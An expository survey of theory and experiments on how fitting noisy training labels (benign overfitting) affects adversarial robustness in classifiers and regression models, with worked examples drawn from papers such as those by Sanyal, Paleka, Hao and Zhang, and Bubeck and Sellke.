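If a training set contains a picture of a truck labelled "frog", a network that fits every training label exactly will classify that picture as a frog. This hardly affects its test accuracy, because the same picture will almost never turn up in a test set. But an attacker can change any other truck picture within the perturbation budget of the mislabelled one into an exact copy of it. The network will then classify the changed picture as a frog, although it still shows a truck.

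Benign overfitting can leave a network's error on natural pictures almost unchanged and still make the network much easier to attack, because a substantial share of those pictures may lie close enough to a mislabelled training picture for an attack to succeed. The larger that share, the more vulnerable the network becomes.

### When the data form tight clusters

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind in *How benign is benign overfitting?*. They assume that the inputs gather in k balls of radius ρ. Together the balls have probability at least c₁, each ball has probability at least c₂/k, and all the inputs in a ball have the same true class. The training set consists of m random examples, and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If

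$$m\;\ge\;\frac{k}{\eta\,c_2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at a budget of 2ρ.

The proof counts wrong labels. A training example falls in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/k. The chance that none of the m examples puts a wrong label in that ball is at most

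$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta c_2}{k}\Big)^m\;\le\; e^{-m\eta c_2/k}\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{k}$$

where the last step uses the required sample size. There are k balls, so the chance that any of them lacks a wrong label is at most δ. Otherwise, every ball contains a mislabelled training point that the classifier has fitted. Two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart, so the attacker can move any input in the ball onto the mislabelled point. Both have the same true class, so the classifier's answer is wrong.

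Suppose ten equally likely balls contain all the data, 1% of the labels are wrong, and we want 95% confidence. Then k = 10, c₁ = c₂ = 1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and the theorem requires 1,000 × ln 200, or about 5,300 training points. About 53 of these will be mislabelled, or roughly five per ball. Each ball has a 0.5% chance of containing no mislabelled points, so the chance that at least one of the ten has none is about 5%. If every ball contains a mislabelled point, the adversarial error is 100% at a budget of twice the ball radius. The natural error can still be zero, because the classifier may be right everywhere except at those 53 isolated points.

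The number of wrong labels matters more here than their share. If only 0.1% of the labels were wrong, the theorem would require 53,000 training points, of which about 53 would again be mislabelled. About that many mislabelled points are needed to be confident that every ball contains one, however many correctly labelled points surround them. So at a fixed noise rate, collecting more data makes an interpolating classifier easier to attack.

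The proof uses only the classifier's predictions at the training points, so the theorem holds for any kind of model. Its assumptions about the data are much more demanding. The result is of interest only if a change of 2ρ is small, so the balls must be small too, but two photographs of different trucks usually differ by far more than any commonly used perturbation budget. Larger balls would probably mix the classes, since CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes are not much further apart than pictures from the same class, according to measurements in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022).

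### Without assumptions about clusters

Paleka and Sanyal's own theorem does without the clusters. It lets us choose any closed and bounded region C of the input space, as long as C has some positive probability μ(C). Let N be the region's covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 at a budget of ρ.

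The balls may now contain both classes, and some may have almost no probability, so Paleka and Sanyal consider only the more common class, which accounts for at least half of μ(C). They then discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of that class. There are at most N such balls, so this removes at most half of the class. The remaining balls therefore hold at least a quarter of μ(C), which gives the factor of 1/4. By the same counting as before, each of them is probable enough to receive a mislabelled member of the class.

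With the ten clusters of the earlier example, this theorem requires about 48,000 training points instead of 5,300 and guarantees an adversarial error of 25% instead of 100%. But it holds for any distribution on a bounded set of inputs.

The freedom to choose C helps when some of the data is crowded together. Suppose a fifth of the data lies in a cube of side ρ and the rest is spread thinly over a much larger space. Under the maximum norm, one ball covers the cube. With 1% wrong labels, about 14,800 training points then guarantee an adversarial error of 5%, whatever the input dimension.

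### The sample size that real images would need

Data that fill more of the space make the covering number enormous. Paleka and Sanyal estimate it for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, at a budget of 0.2 in the maximum norm, which gives balls of radius 0.1. Their rough formula, (1/radius)^784, gives a required sample size of at least 10^784. But a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.1 is a cube of side 0.2, so five balls span each dimension. The covering number of the cube of all possible images is therefore 5^784, or about 10^548, and the other factors in the theorem add only a few powers of ten. The correction makes no practical difference, since both figures far exceed the 50,000 training images used in the experiments they wanted to explain.

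Real images occupy only a small part of that cube, so Paleka and Sanyal also test whether the theorem could fit the results if the data has few dimensions. For data with k dimensions, the covering number grows like (1/ρ)^k, so quadrupling the budget should divide the noise rate needed for a given adversarial error by 4^k. One CIFAR-10 network reached 80% adversarial error with 70% label noise at a budget of 0.001, and with 10% label noise at a budget of 0.004. The noise rate therefore fell by a factor of 7, which gives a k of about 1.4. This is implausibly low, since Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of a single class have about 10 dimensions.

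A better proof could not close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show this with inputs spread evenly over the surface of the unit sphere in d dimensions, where the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. They take 1.01^d training points, which is about 19 trillion at CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, and allow any rate of label noise below 100%. The classifier they construct gives the true class everywhere except at the training points, where it gives the training label. Its adversarial error approaches zero as d grows, for any perturbation budget below 1/4.

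This works because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always about 1.4 apart. Almost no new input comes within 1/4 of a training point, so the wrong labels make hardly any new inputs vulnerable. In high dimensions, nearly every input in this example belongs to one class, but the distances between points do not depend on the classes. Any theorem that covers all data and all interpolating classifiers must hold for this case too, so it cannot guarantee vulnerability from a realistic number of training examples.

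### Fitting noisy numbers

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, obtain a result with the same strength and the same limit for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. They assume that each training value is the true value plus random noise ξ, so a "wrong label" is a value that is somewhat off. They consider every estimator that fits all n training values to within a tolerance δ, whereas earlier work on linear regression dealt with particular estimators. They measure the largest squared error that an attacker can cause by moving each input by up to a distance r, averaged over inputs.

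Without an attacker, fitting the noise exactly need not slow the rate at which the error shrinks as the data grow. With an attacker, it adds a cost proportional to

$$\int \mathbb{E}\,\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. For each input x, the attacker looks at the training points within reach and picks the one with the most noise. The model has to reproduce that noise, apart from the slack.

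The added error is negligible when δ exceeds a constant multiple of √(ln n). The largest of n Gaussian noise values is about that size, so a model with that much slack does not have to fit the noise. When δ is small, the added error grows like nr^d, where d is the number of dimensions, until r reaches about n^(−1/d), roughly the spacing between neighbouring training points. From there on, the error no longer shrinks towards zero as the data grow. For somewhat larger r, it increases without limit as the data grow, and a model that always predicts zero does better. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size, since more data put more noisy points within the attacker's reach.

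They also simulated a one-dimensional case, fitting the curve x³ − x between −2 and 2 from 80 noisy values. The figures are median squared errors over 100 repetitions.

| Method | How closely it fits the noisy values | No attack | Attack with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial smoothing | It averages the noise out | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, changed only at the training points | To within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
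| The same, changed only at the training points | To within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with weights that force an exact fit | Exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exactly | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer neural network with the smallest weights that fit | Exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The smoothing method with a slack of 0.3 differs from plain smoothing only at isolated points, so the two have the same error without an attack. Under attack, its error is three times that of plain smoothing. The local polynomial that fits exactly shows the same effect, even though its error without attacks is known to shrink at the best possible rate as the data grows. The neural network's results are harder to interpret, because it was inaccurate before any attack and its error varied widely between repetitions.

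Peng and Yang conclude that no neural network that fits its noisy training data closely can be optimally robust, whatever its architecture. They acknowledge that high dimension weakens the effect, but their conclusion needs more caution for images than they give it. The threshold scales as n^(−1/d). With 50,000 training points, this is 0.004 in two dimensions, 0.34 in ten and 0.996 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, where each input value runs from 0 to 1. So if the data filled the whole cube evenly, as the theorem assumes, an attacker would need changes nearly as large as the cube to reach the threshold, apart from constant factors. The small changes that fool image classifiers are far below that threshold, and real images don't fill the cube.

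### How a network can spread the damage

The classifiers in these proofs can be wrong at a single point and right immediately next to it. A trained network cannot change its answers so abruptly, so fitting one wrong label may require changing them over a wider region. Paleka and Sanyal think this is why real networks are so much more vulnerable than the theorem guarantees. They think the implicit bias of training favours interpolating solutions that spread errors around each wrong label.

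In one example, the data lie on a horizontal line segment in the plane, with class 0 on the left half and class 1 on the right. Some of the class 0 points are mislabelled as 1. A classifier could fit each mislabelled point by predicting 1 on a tiny interval around it, which makes only the inputs within ρ, the furthest an attacker can move an input, vulnerable on either side. It could also predict 1 on a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line only at the mislabelled point and whose broad head lies just above the line, within a distance of ρ. An attacker can then change the prediction for any class 0 point beneath the head by pushing it up into the head.

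Suppose the line is 100 units long, the budget is 0.1 and there are five such wrong labels. The narrow intervals make at most 1% of inputs vulnerable. If each T instead has a head 4 units wide and the heads don't overlap, 20% are vulnerable. Both classifiers fit the same labels and make practically no errors on ordinary data, which never leave the line. The second classifier's vulnerability comes from the width of the heads, which depends on the learning method and not on the wrong labels themselves. Its adversarial examples also lie off the data manifold, as they do in the dimpled manifold model.

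Paleka and Sanyal looked for this pattern in a small network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They gave it 50 training points in three dimensions, where the class depended on the first coordinate and the third hardly varied. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained the network until it fitted them all. Within the plane where the data lay, moving an input by up to 0.04 could change the network's answer only in small discs around the mislabelled points. But when they moved the whole plane by 0.04 along the third coordinate, the network assigned almost all of it to one class, and when they moved it the other way, the network assigned almost all of it to the other class. An attacker could therefore change the network's answer for practically every input. The same happened in all three runs.

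A possible reason is that a mislabelled point and its correctly labelled neighbours differ very little, so a network can separate them only by becoming highly sensitive to small differences, including those in the third coordinate. That sensitivity would then affect inputs far from the mislabelled point. However, 50 points in three dimensions are much simpler than a set of photographs, and Paleka and Sanyal offer the T shape as an illustration, not an exact account of what networks do. They conjecture, but don't prove, that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples that guarantees vulnerability grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and dimensions.

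A model too rigid to fit wrong labels can be both accurate and robust on data where a more flexible model that fits them is accurate but not robust. Sanyal and colleagues show this by comparing two families of classifiers on a distribution they construct on a line. The first family uses parity rules, which depend on whether a count of binary digits is odd or even. These classifiers can't fit the wrong labels, and given enough data, the one with the fewest training errors has no natural error and no adversarial error at budgets below 1/4. The second family consists of unions of intervals. One of these can fit every wrong label and still have no natural error, but any that fits them all has an adversarial error of at least 10%, even at the smallest budget.

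Wrong labels may also change which features a network uses across all its inputs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment on Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects, with between 20% and 100% of the labels assigned at random. Three standard networks lost their preference for low spatial frequencies as the proportion of random labels increased. Low frequencies carry the broad shapes in a picture, and high frequencies carry the fine detail, which a small perturbation can alter more easily. Wrong labels could therefore make a network vulnerable even on inputs far from any wrongly labelled example. But the experiment did not measure adversarial error, and when all the labels are random, there is no connection between shapes and labels to learn.

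### Experiments with added label noise

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect of label noise using two MNIST images, a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1. They made 4,000 training examples by repeatedly picking one of the two and adding random noise to its pixels. They flipped a share of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They then attacked the network with PGD, using 400 steps and a budget of 64/255, about a quarter of the pixel range.

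Only the pixel noise distinguishes one copy of the 0 from another, so it controls how easily the network can memorise. With a variance of 0.1, the copies were so similar that the network couldn't distinguish the mislabelled ones. Its training error stayed high, and its test and adversarial errors stayed low. With a variance of 0.5, the network fitted every label. Test error rose as the share of wrong labels increased, and adversarial error rose more.

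The results at the intermediate variance of 0.3 are the most informative. At low levels of label noise, the network did not fit the wrong labels, and both its test error and its adversarial error were zero. At higher levels it began to fit them, and adversarial error rose rapidly while test error remained very low. This supports the claim that memorising contributes to vulnerability, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because label noise increased as well.

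Sanyal and colleagues also projected the activations just before the network's last layer onto two dimensions, and found that most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points. For instance, attacked 0s that the network classified as 1s lay next to training 0s mislabelled as 1s. We would expect this from the theorem, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem, because activations near the last layer largely reflect the class the network predicts. Any two 0s that it classifies as 1s are therefore likely to be near each other there.

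The timing is also consistent with the theorem. By iteration 20 the network had learned to separate the correctly labelled examples but had not fitted the wrong labels, and far fewer attacks succeeded than at iteration 160, when it had fitted them all. Stopping early might therefore protect a network by preventing it from fitting label noise. But a network also changes in other ways during those 140 iterations, so fitting the wrong labels may not explain the whole difference.

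The effect was just as clear on full-sized datasets. Sanyal and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a share of the labels randomised, then did the same on CIFAR-10 with three common architectures, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. In every case, adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels, while natural error rose much more slowly.

Natural error did rise, though, so part of the increase in adversarial error is ordinary inaccuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) analyses a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian clusters and has a fixed number of weights per training example. When the classifier fits every label, its natural error shrinks towards zero as the training set grows if the labels are all correct, but stays above a positive constant if some are wrong. Stopping training early avoids this problem.

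Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels. Accuracy on held-out images rose at first, then fell sharply as the networks fitted the wrong labels. With 20% label noise, wider networks lost less accuracy. Network size may therefore affect how much label noise raises adversarial error beyond the loss of accuracy.

### Random, malicious and human mistakes

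These experiments and theorems assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. An attacker who could tamper with the training set would choose which labels to corrupt, and we might expect that to do much more harm. Paleka and Sanyal prove that uniform noise is worse than this comparison suggests. They imagine a poisoner who adds N mislabelled points of its own choosing to the training set, where N is a share η of m. Uniform noise at the same rate η then makes at least half as many inputs vulnerable, provided that the attacker gets twice the budget and the training set grows to

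$$T=\frac{2m}{R}\Big(\ln N+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

where R is the share of inputs that the poisoner makes vulnerable. (Both shares count only the inputs within reach of a wrong label.) Random errors are bound to fall near most of the poisoner's chosen points eventually, and the logarithms allow for the wait until they have reached the last of them.

Paleka and Sanyal describe uniform noise as almost as harmful as poisoning, which is true of growth rates but less so of actual numbers. Suppose the poisoner adds 100 mislabelled points, which are 1% of m = 10,000, and makes half of all inputs vulnerable. To guarantee with 95% confidence that a quarter of inputs are vulnerable, uniform noise needs a training set of about 304,000 points with about 3,000 wrong labels, thirty times as many as the poisoner used. Doubling the attacker's budget is also a large concession in high dimensions, because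 it multiplies the volume within reach by 2^d.

Non-uniform noise can also be much less harmful than uniform noise. A wrong label endangers only the inputs near it, so it does little damage where inputs are rare. Paleka and Sanyal make this precise with data of which half falls into A common kinds and half into B rare kinds, where B is much larger than A. Each kind occupies its own interval on a line, and the true class is 0 everywhere. They compare flipping each label with probability η to flipping only the labels of rare kinds with probability 2η, which gives the same expected number of wrong labels.

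If the size of the training set is proportional to A, up to logarithmic factors, every classifier that fits the uniform noise has an adversarial error of at least 1/8. If the noise is confined to the long tail, some classifier fits all the labels with an adversarial error of only about A/B. With 10 common kinds and 10,000 rare ones, a wrong label in a common kind makes about 1,000 times as much of the distribution vulnerable as one in a rare kind.

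Human annotators probably make more of their mistakes on unusual pictures, so their errors may resemble this milder kind of noise. Paleka and Sanyal tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), using versions that human annotators had relabelled. In CIFAR-10, three people labelled each picture and the majority decided. About 9% of the new labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks until they fitted all the human labels. They trained other networks on the original labels, and others on labels with uniform noise at the same rates. They then attacked the networks with PGD at a range of budgets.

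On both datasets, the networks that fitted uniform label noise had higher adversarial error than those that fitted the same amount of human label noise. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted human label noise was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

The pictures that annotators mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores than their class average, which Paleka and Sanyal take as a sign that these pictures belong to the long tail. That inference holds only if the scores were computed with the original labels, since wrong labels get high scores too. People may also tend to confuse classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs. To fit such a mistake, a network may only have to shift a nearby boundary, whereas a random label can force it to create a new region of errors among pictures it would otherwise classify correctly.

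Both CIFAR-10 networks were vulnerable, and fitting about 4,500 human mistakes among 50,000 labels made little difference. The original labels contain mistakes too. Sanyal and colleagues found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they report that removing wrong labels does not by itself make a network robust. But the original CIFAR-10 labels presumably contain far fewer than 4,500 mistakes. If fitting 4,500 barely changes adversarial error, fitting the smaller number in the original set is unlikely to be the main reason that ordinary networks are so easy to fool.

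## Whether data can be memorised without vulnerability

A wrong label makes a classifier vulnerable if an attacker can reach the mislabelled point, but fitting labels exactly may or may not be harmful in itself. A model that fits all its training labels might be fragile because some of them are wrong or because fitting them distorted its predictions elsewhere, but neither is inevitable. In simple models, we can work out exactly what the model stored and what an attacker can do with it.

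### The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. It trains by storing the examples, so it is about as pure a memoriser as a classifier can be. If memorising caused adversarial vulnerability, this rule should be among the easiest classifiers to fool.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour rule with neural networks on a toy problem. The inputs form blobs scattered over a plane, and each blob belongs to one of two classes. They trained three networks for 200 passes over the data: one with two layers of 100 neurons, one with two layers of 1,000, and one with four layers of 100. Plots show that all three networks had much simpler decision boundaries than the nearest-neighbour rule. The rule left wider margins around the blobs and was much more robust. The comparison is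 visual and two-dimensional, but the reason for the result holds in any number of dimensions.

Let 2s be the smallest distance between two training examples with different labels. If an attacker changes a training example by less than s, the result is still more than s away from every example with a different label, so its nearest example has the right label. No classifier that fits the data can guarantee a larger radius around every example, because the regions around the closest pair would overlap. If a new input is at distance r from a training example of its own class, the nearest-neighbour rule still classifies it correctly after any change smaller than s − r. The rule is therefore robust when each class is densely sampled compared with the gap between classes.

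This rule stores every example, yet almost every example has a memorisation score of zero. If we remove one example from a blob, its nearest remaining neighbour almost always has the same label, so the rule still gives the same answer.

Wrong labels change the picture. The nearest-neighbour rule assigns each training example a whole cell of the input space, so a mislabelled example in the middle of a blob makes its entire cell wrong. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and an attacker can reach the cells of k examples. The chance that at least one of those cells is wrong is

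$$1-(1-\eta)^k$$

With 1% of labels wrong and 100 cells within reach, this is 63%, while the natural error is only about 1%.

The rule's robustness on blobs doesn't carry over to photographs, because the classes in CIFAR-10 don't form tight clusters and r is usually too large for the guarantee to apply. Other models that store their data also give mixed results. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2025) finds that the robustness of dense Hopfield networks, which can settle into stored patterns, depends on the learning regime.

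### Wrong labels that nobody can reach

A classifier can memorise even wrong labels without becoming vulnerable if the mislabelled points are far enough from other inputs. Paleka and Sanyal rely on this in their sphere example, where a classifier fits an exponentially large noisy training set.

The proof bounds the chance that a new input x lies within the budget of a training point z. Both lie on the unit sphere, so

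$$\|x-z\|^2=2-2\,x\cdot z$$

At a budget of 1/4, the attacker can reach z only if x · z is at least 1 − 1/32, or about 0.97. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so x · z is nearly always close to zero. The chance that it exceeds 0.97 is below (1/4)^(d−1), where d is the number of dimensions. Multiplying this bound by the number of training points gives an upper limit on the share of inputs from which the attacker can reach a wrongly labelled point.

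With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and about 19 trillion training points, that share is below 10^(−1,800). A larger share of inputs, though still less than 10^(−40), is within reach of the true class boundary. So the remaining vulnerability comes almost entirely from the true boundary, and a classifier with no wrong labels would have it too.

The example also works if each wrong label covers a ball of radius 1/2 instead of a single point. The adversarial error still approaches zero as d grows, because random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

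The example says little about photographs, though, which are not spread evenly over a sphere.

### Accurate but fragile linear regression

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) gives an example where fitting wrong values does great damage even though they lie far from new inputs. Hao and Zhang study linear regression, where the true value for an input x is x · θ for some weight vector θ, and each training value includes random noise with variance σ². There are more input dimensions than training examples, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Hao and Zhang take the shortest of these, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

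They measure standard risk, the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true value on new inputs. For adversarial risk, an attacker first moves each input by a distance of up to ε to make that squared difference as large as possible. The best direction for an attack on a linear model is along its weight vector θ̂, or directly opposite, and a move of length ε changes the prediction by ε‖θ̂‖. If R is the standard risk, the adversarial risk satisfies

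$$\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2+R\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{adv}}\;\le\;2\big(\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2+R\big)$$

Once the standard risk is small, the adversarial risk depends almost entirely on the length of the weight vector.

Hao and Zhang prove that under the usual conditions for benign overfitting, and with enough noise, the standard risk tends to zero as the training set grows, while the adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed perturbation budget above zero. A model that used the true weights would withstand small perturbations, because those weights have a finite length.

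When the training data contain no noise, the exact fit here is robust. Its weight vector is the projection of θ onto the span of the training inputs, so it is never longer than θ.

### Why the noise lengthens the weights

The mechanism is easiest to see when the inputs vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and weakly in D others, which have equal variances that add up to T. Let uᵢ be the part of training input i that lies in the weak directions, and ξᵢ the noise in its training value. Each uᵢ has a squared length of about T, and when D is much larger than the number of examples n, the uᵢ are almost perpendicular to each other.

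The model can therefore absorb the noise in one example with hardly any effect on the others. It adds a small multiple of uᵢ to its weights for each example:

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\xi_i}{T}\,u_i$$

At training input i, this changes the prediction by (ξᵢ/T) × ‖uᵢ‖², or about ξᵢ, which is what an exact fit requires. The squared length of the added weights is

$$\|w\|^2\;\approx\;\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\xi_i^2}{T^2}\,T\;\approx\;\frac{n\sigma^2}{T}$$

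A new input also has a weak part u, but it is almost perpendicular to every stored uᵢ. The product u · uᵢ has mean zero and variance D × (T/D)², or T²/D. The squared error that the added weights cause on new inputs is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}(w\cdot u)^2\;\approx\;\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\xi_i^2}{T^2}\cdot\frac{T^2}{D}\;\approx\;\frac{n\sigma^2}{D}$$

With 10,000 examples, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10 million weak directions with a total variance of 1, the squared length of the added weights is 10,000 × 0.01, or 100. Their length is therefore 10, so an input change of length 0.1 can move the prediction by 1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The added test error is only 100 divided by 10 million, or 0.00001.

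A random change of the same length in the weak directions would typically move the prediction by about 0.0003. The attacker moves it about 3,000 times as far by pushing along w, which combines all the stored noise into a single direction. New inputs almost never point that way by chance, so the test error doesn't reveal the vulnerability.

The two formulas depend on different properties of the data. If we change one quantity at a time, we get the following results:

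| Case | Shift in prediction from an attack of length 0.1 | Added squared test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 billion weak directions, same total variance | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Total variance of 100, same number of directions | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 1 million training examples | 10 | 0.001 |

Having more weak directions makes overfitting more benign but doesn't make the model more robust. More total variance in those directions does, because the model can then fit the same noise with smaller weights. The inputs also become longer, so an attack of length 0.1 is a smaller change relative to them. More data makes the model more fragile, as in the theorems about mislabelled clusters, but here the attacker doesn't need to move the input anywhere near a noisy example.

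### Leaving some of the noise unfitted

Ridge regression penalises long weight vectors, with strength λ, so it does not fit the training data exactly. In the worked example, it replaces the factor 1/T in the added weights with 1/(T + nλ). With nλ = 9, the model fits only a tenth of each noise value, and the length of the added weights falls from 10 to 1.

Suppose there is one strong direction, with a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1. The penalty then makes the model both more robust and more accurate. The attack of length 0.1 moves the prediction by about 0.14 instead of 1, and the test error falls from about 0.00001 to 0.000002, even though the penalty shrinks the useful weight by about 0.1%.

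This works because the signal and the weak directions are clearly separated. Hao and Zhang also consider data in which the variances and the true weights taper off slowly, with no clear break between signal and noise. They prove that, at any strength of the penalty, either the adversarial risk grows without limit or the ratio of the standard risk to that of the exact fit does. The exact fit's standard risk is shrinking to zero, so a penalised model could still be robust with a standard risk that shrinks more slowly. The theorem is therefore weaker than Hao and Zhang's description of it as a proof that the two risks cannot both be small.

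Hao and Zhang extend their first result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network is almost linear in its weights, so the same mechanism applies. But the theorem requires many more input dimensions than training examples, and CIFAR-10 has far fewer dimensions than examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks has this limitation. The result shows how a network can be both highly accurate and extremely fragile, but it doesn't yet explain why image classifiers are.

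### Classifiers that fit noise and stay robust

However, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) seems to show that memorising data need not make a classifier vulnerable. It proves that adversarial training can produce a linear classifier that fits every noisy label and still has close to the lowest possible adversarial error.

Their data form two clouds, centred at μ and −μ, with independent random variation in each of d dimensions. A small share η of the labels is wrong. For a linear classifier, the worst attack on each example has a simple formula, so adversarial training minimises

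$$\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\big(-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)$$

where each label yᵢ is 1 or −1. The second term in the exponent penalises large weights. For changes measured by straight-line distance, q is 2 and ‖θ‖_q is the ordinary length of the weight vector.

Chen and colleagues require the dimension d to exceed a constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² log n, where n is the number of examples. If n stays fixed and ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4), the adversarial error then approaches η as d grows. It cannot go lower, because they count errors against noisy test labels, a share η of which are wrong.

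A simpler classifier shows why this is possible. Suppose there are 50 training examples in a million dimensions, five of the labels are wrong, and ‖μ‖ is d^0.3, or about 63. We can form a weight vector by adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label:

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{50}y_i x_i$$

The 45 correct labels contribute 45μ and the five wrong ones subtract 5μ, which leaves 40μ plus random variation. A mislabelled example's own contribution to the weights moves its score by about a million towards the wrong label, while the 40μ moves it only about 160,000 towards the true one. The classifier therefore fits the wrong labels as well as the correct ones.

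The centre of each cloud is about 21 units from this classifier's decision boundary, and random variation in that direction has a standard deviation of only 1. An attacker who can move each point by at most 1 unit can therefore change almost none of the classifier's predictions. If all 50 labels had been correct, the distance would have been about 26, so the five wrong labels reduced the margin by roughly a fifth. This classifier needed no adversarial training, which suggests that its robustness comes mostly from the data.

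The total variance T of the directions that store the noise explains the apparent conflict with Hao and Zhang. Their theorem applies when nσ² is much larger than T. In Chen and colleagues' model, each of the d dimensions has a variance of about 1, so T is about d, which must be larger than n². With this much variance, storing a wrong label takes very little weight. Hao and Zhang also regard the two results as consistent, and attribute the difference to the low noise level that Chen and colleagues assume.

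Chen and colleagues tested their result with 50 training examples, 10% label noise and 2,000 test examples. The classifiers reached zero training error in every setting. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, adversarial error fell steadily towards 10% as the dimension grew. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, below the theorem's threshold, adversarial error fell at first and then rose. Two-layer neural networks showed very similar trends.

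This was an easy test for the classifiers, because the attacker could move each input by a straight-line distance of at most 0.1, a tenth of the typical variation in a single coordinate. In other runs, the attacker could change every coordinate by up to 0.01. Image datasets are also far from satisfying the condition on dimension. Even if we ignore the constant, n² log n stays below 3,072 only for training sets of up to about 30 images. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies the question in a more realistic kind of network, but describes guarantees for transformers in general as an open problem.

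### The law of robustness

These examples all use particular models. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) ask how many parameters any model needs to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the steepest slope of the function f. If Lip(f) is small, a small change in the input cannot change the output much.

Suppose the model has p parameters and its average squared error on n training examples is below the noise variance σ² by at least γ. It must then have fitted some of the noise. The law is

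$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\gamma\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\gamma\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A model with about n parameters can usually fit n values, but its slope must then be at least of order γ√d. To keep the slope constant as n and d grow, the model needs about nd parameters, or d times as many.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that small changes to them change the function only slightly. Its main assumption about the data is isoperimetry, which *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states as follows. For every bounded function f with slope at most L,

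$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

where c is a constant. In other words, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every input when the dimension is high. This holds for Gaussian inputs with a typical length of about 1, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The proof compares how hard it is to fit noise with how many functions the model can represent. To fit the noise, a function has to take higher values where the noise is positive and lower values where it is negative. This is difficult for a smooth function because, under isoperimetry, such a function hardly varies. For one fixed function with slope L, the chance of matching the noise well enough is roughly exp(−ndγ²/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.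 One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about ndγ²/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The small Inception network that memorised random labels has about 1.65 million parameters, so the law would give a slope of at least about 10γ, ignoring the unknown constants. This is only an illustration, because photographs probably don't satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions. If the relevant dimension is smaller, the number of parameters required is smaller too.

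*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* removes the isoperimetry assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) also relaxes it, as well as the requirements that the model has a single output and that the training examples are independent.

The law gives only a minimum slope, and a model with nd parameters can still be much steeper than that. The law therefore doesn't show that adding parameters makes a model robust, and Hao and Zhang present their result as a refutation of that idea.

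The linear regression example also has too few parameters for a smooth fit. It has about 10 million weights for 10,000 examples, but because its inputs also have about 10 million dimensions, the law would require about 100 billion parameters. A linear model always has one weight per input dimension, so p equals d and the minimum slope is about γ√n, however many dimensions are added.

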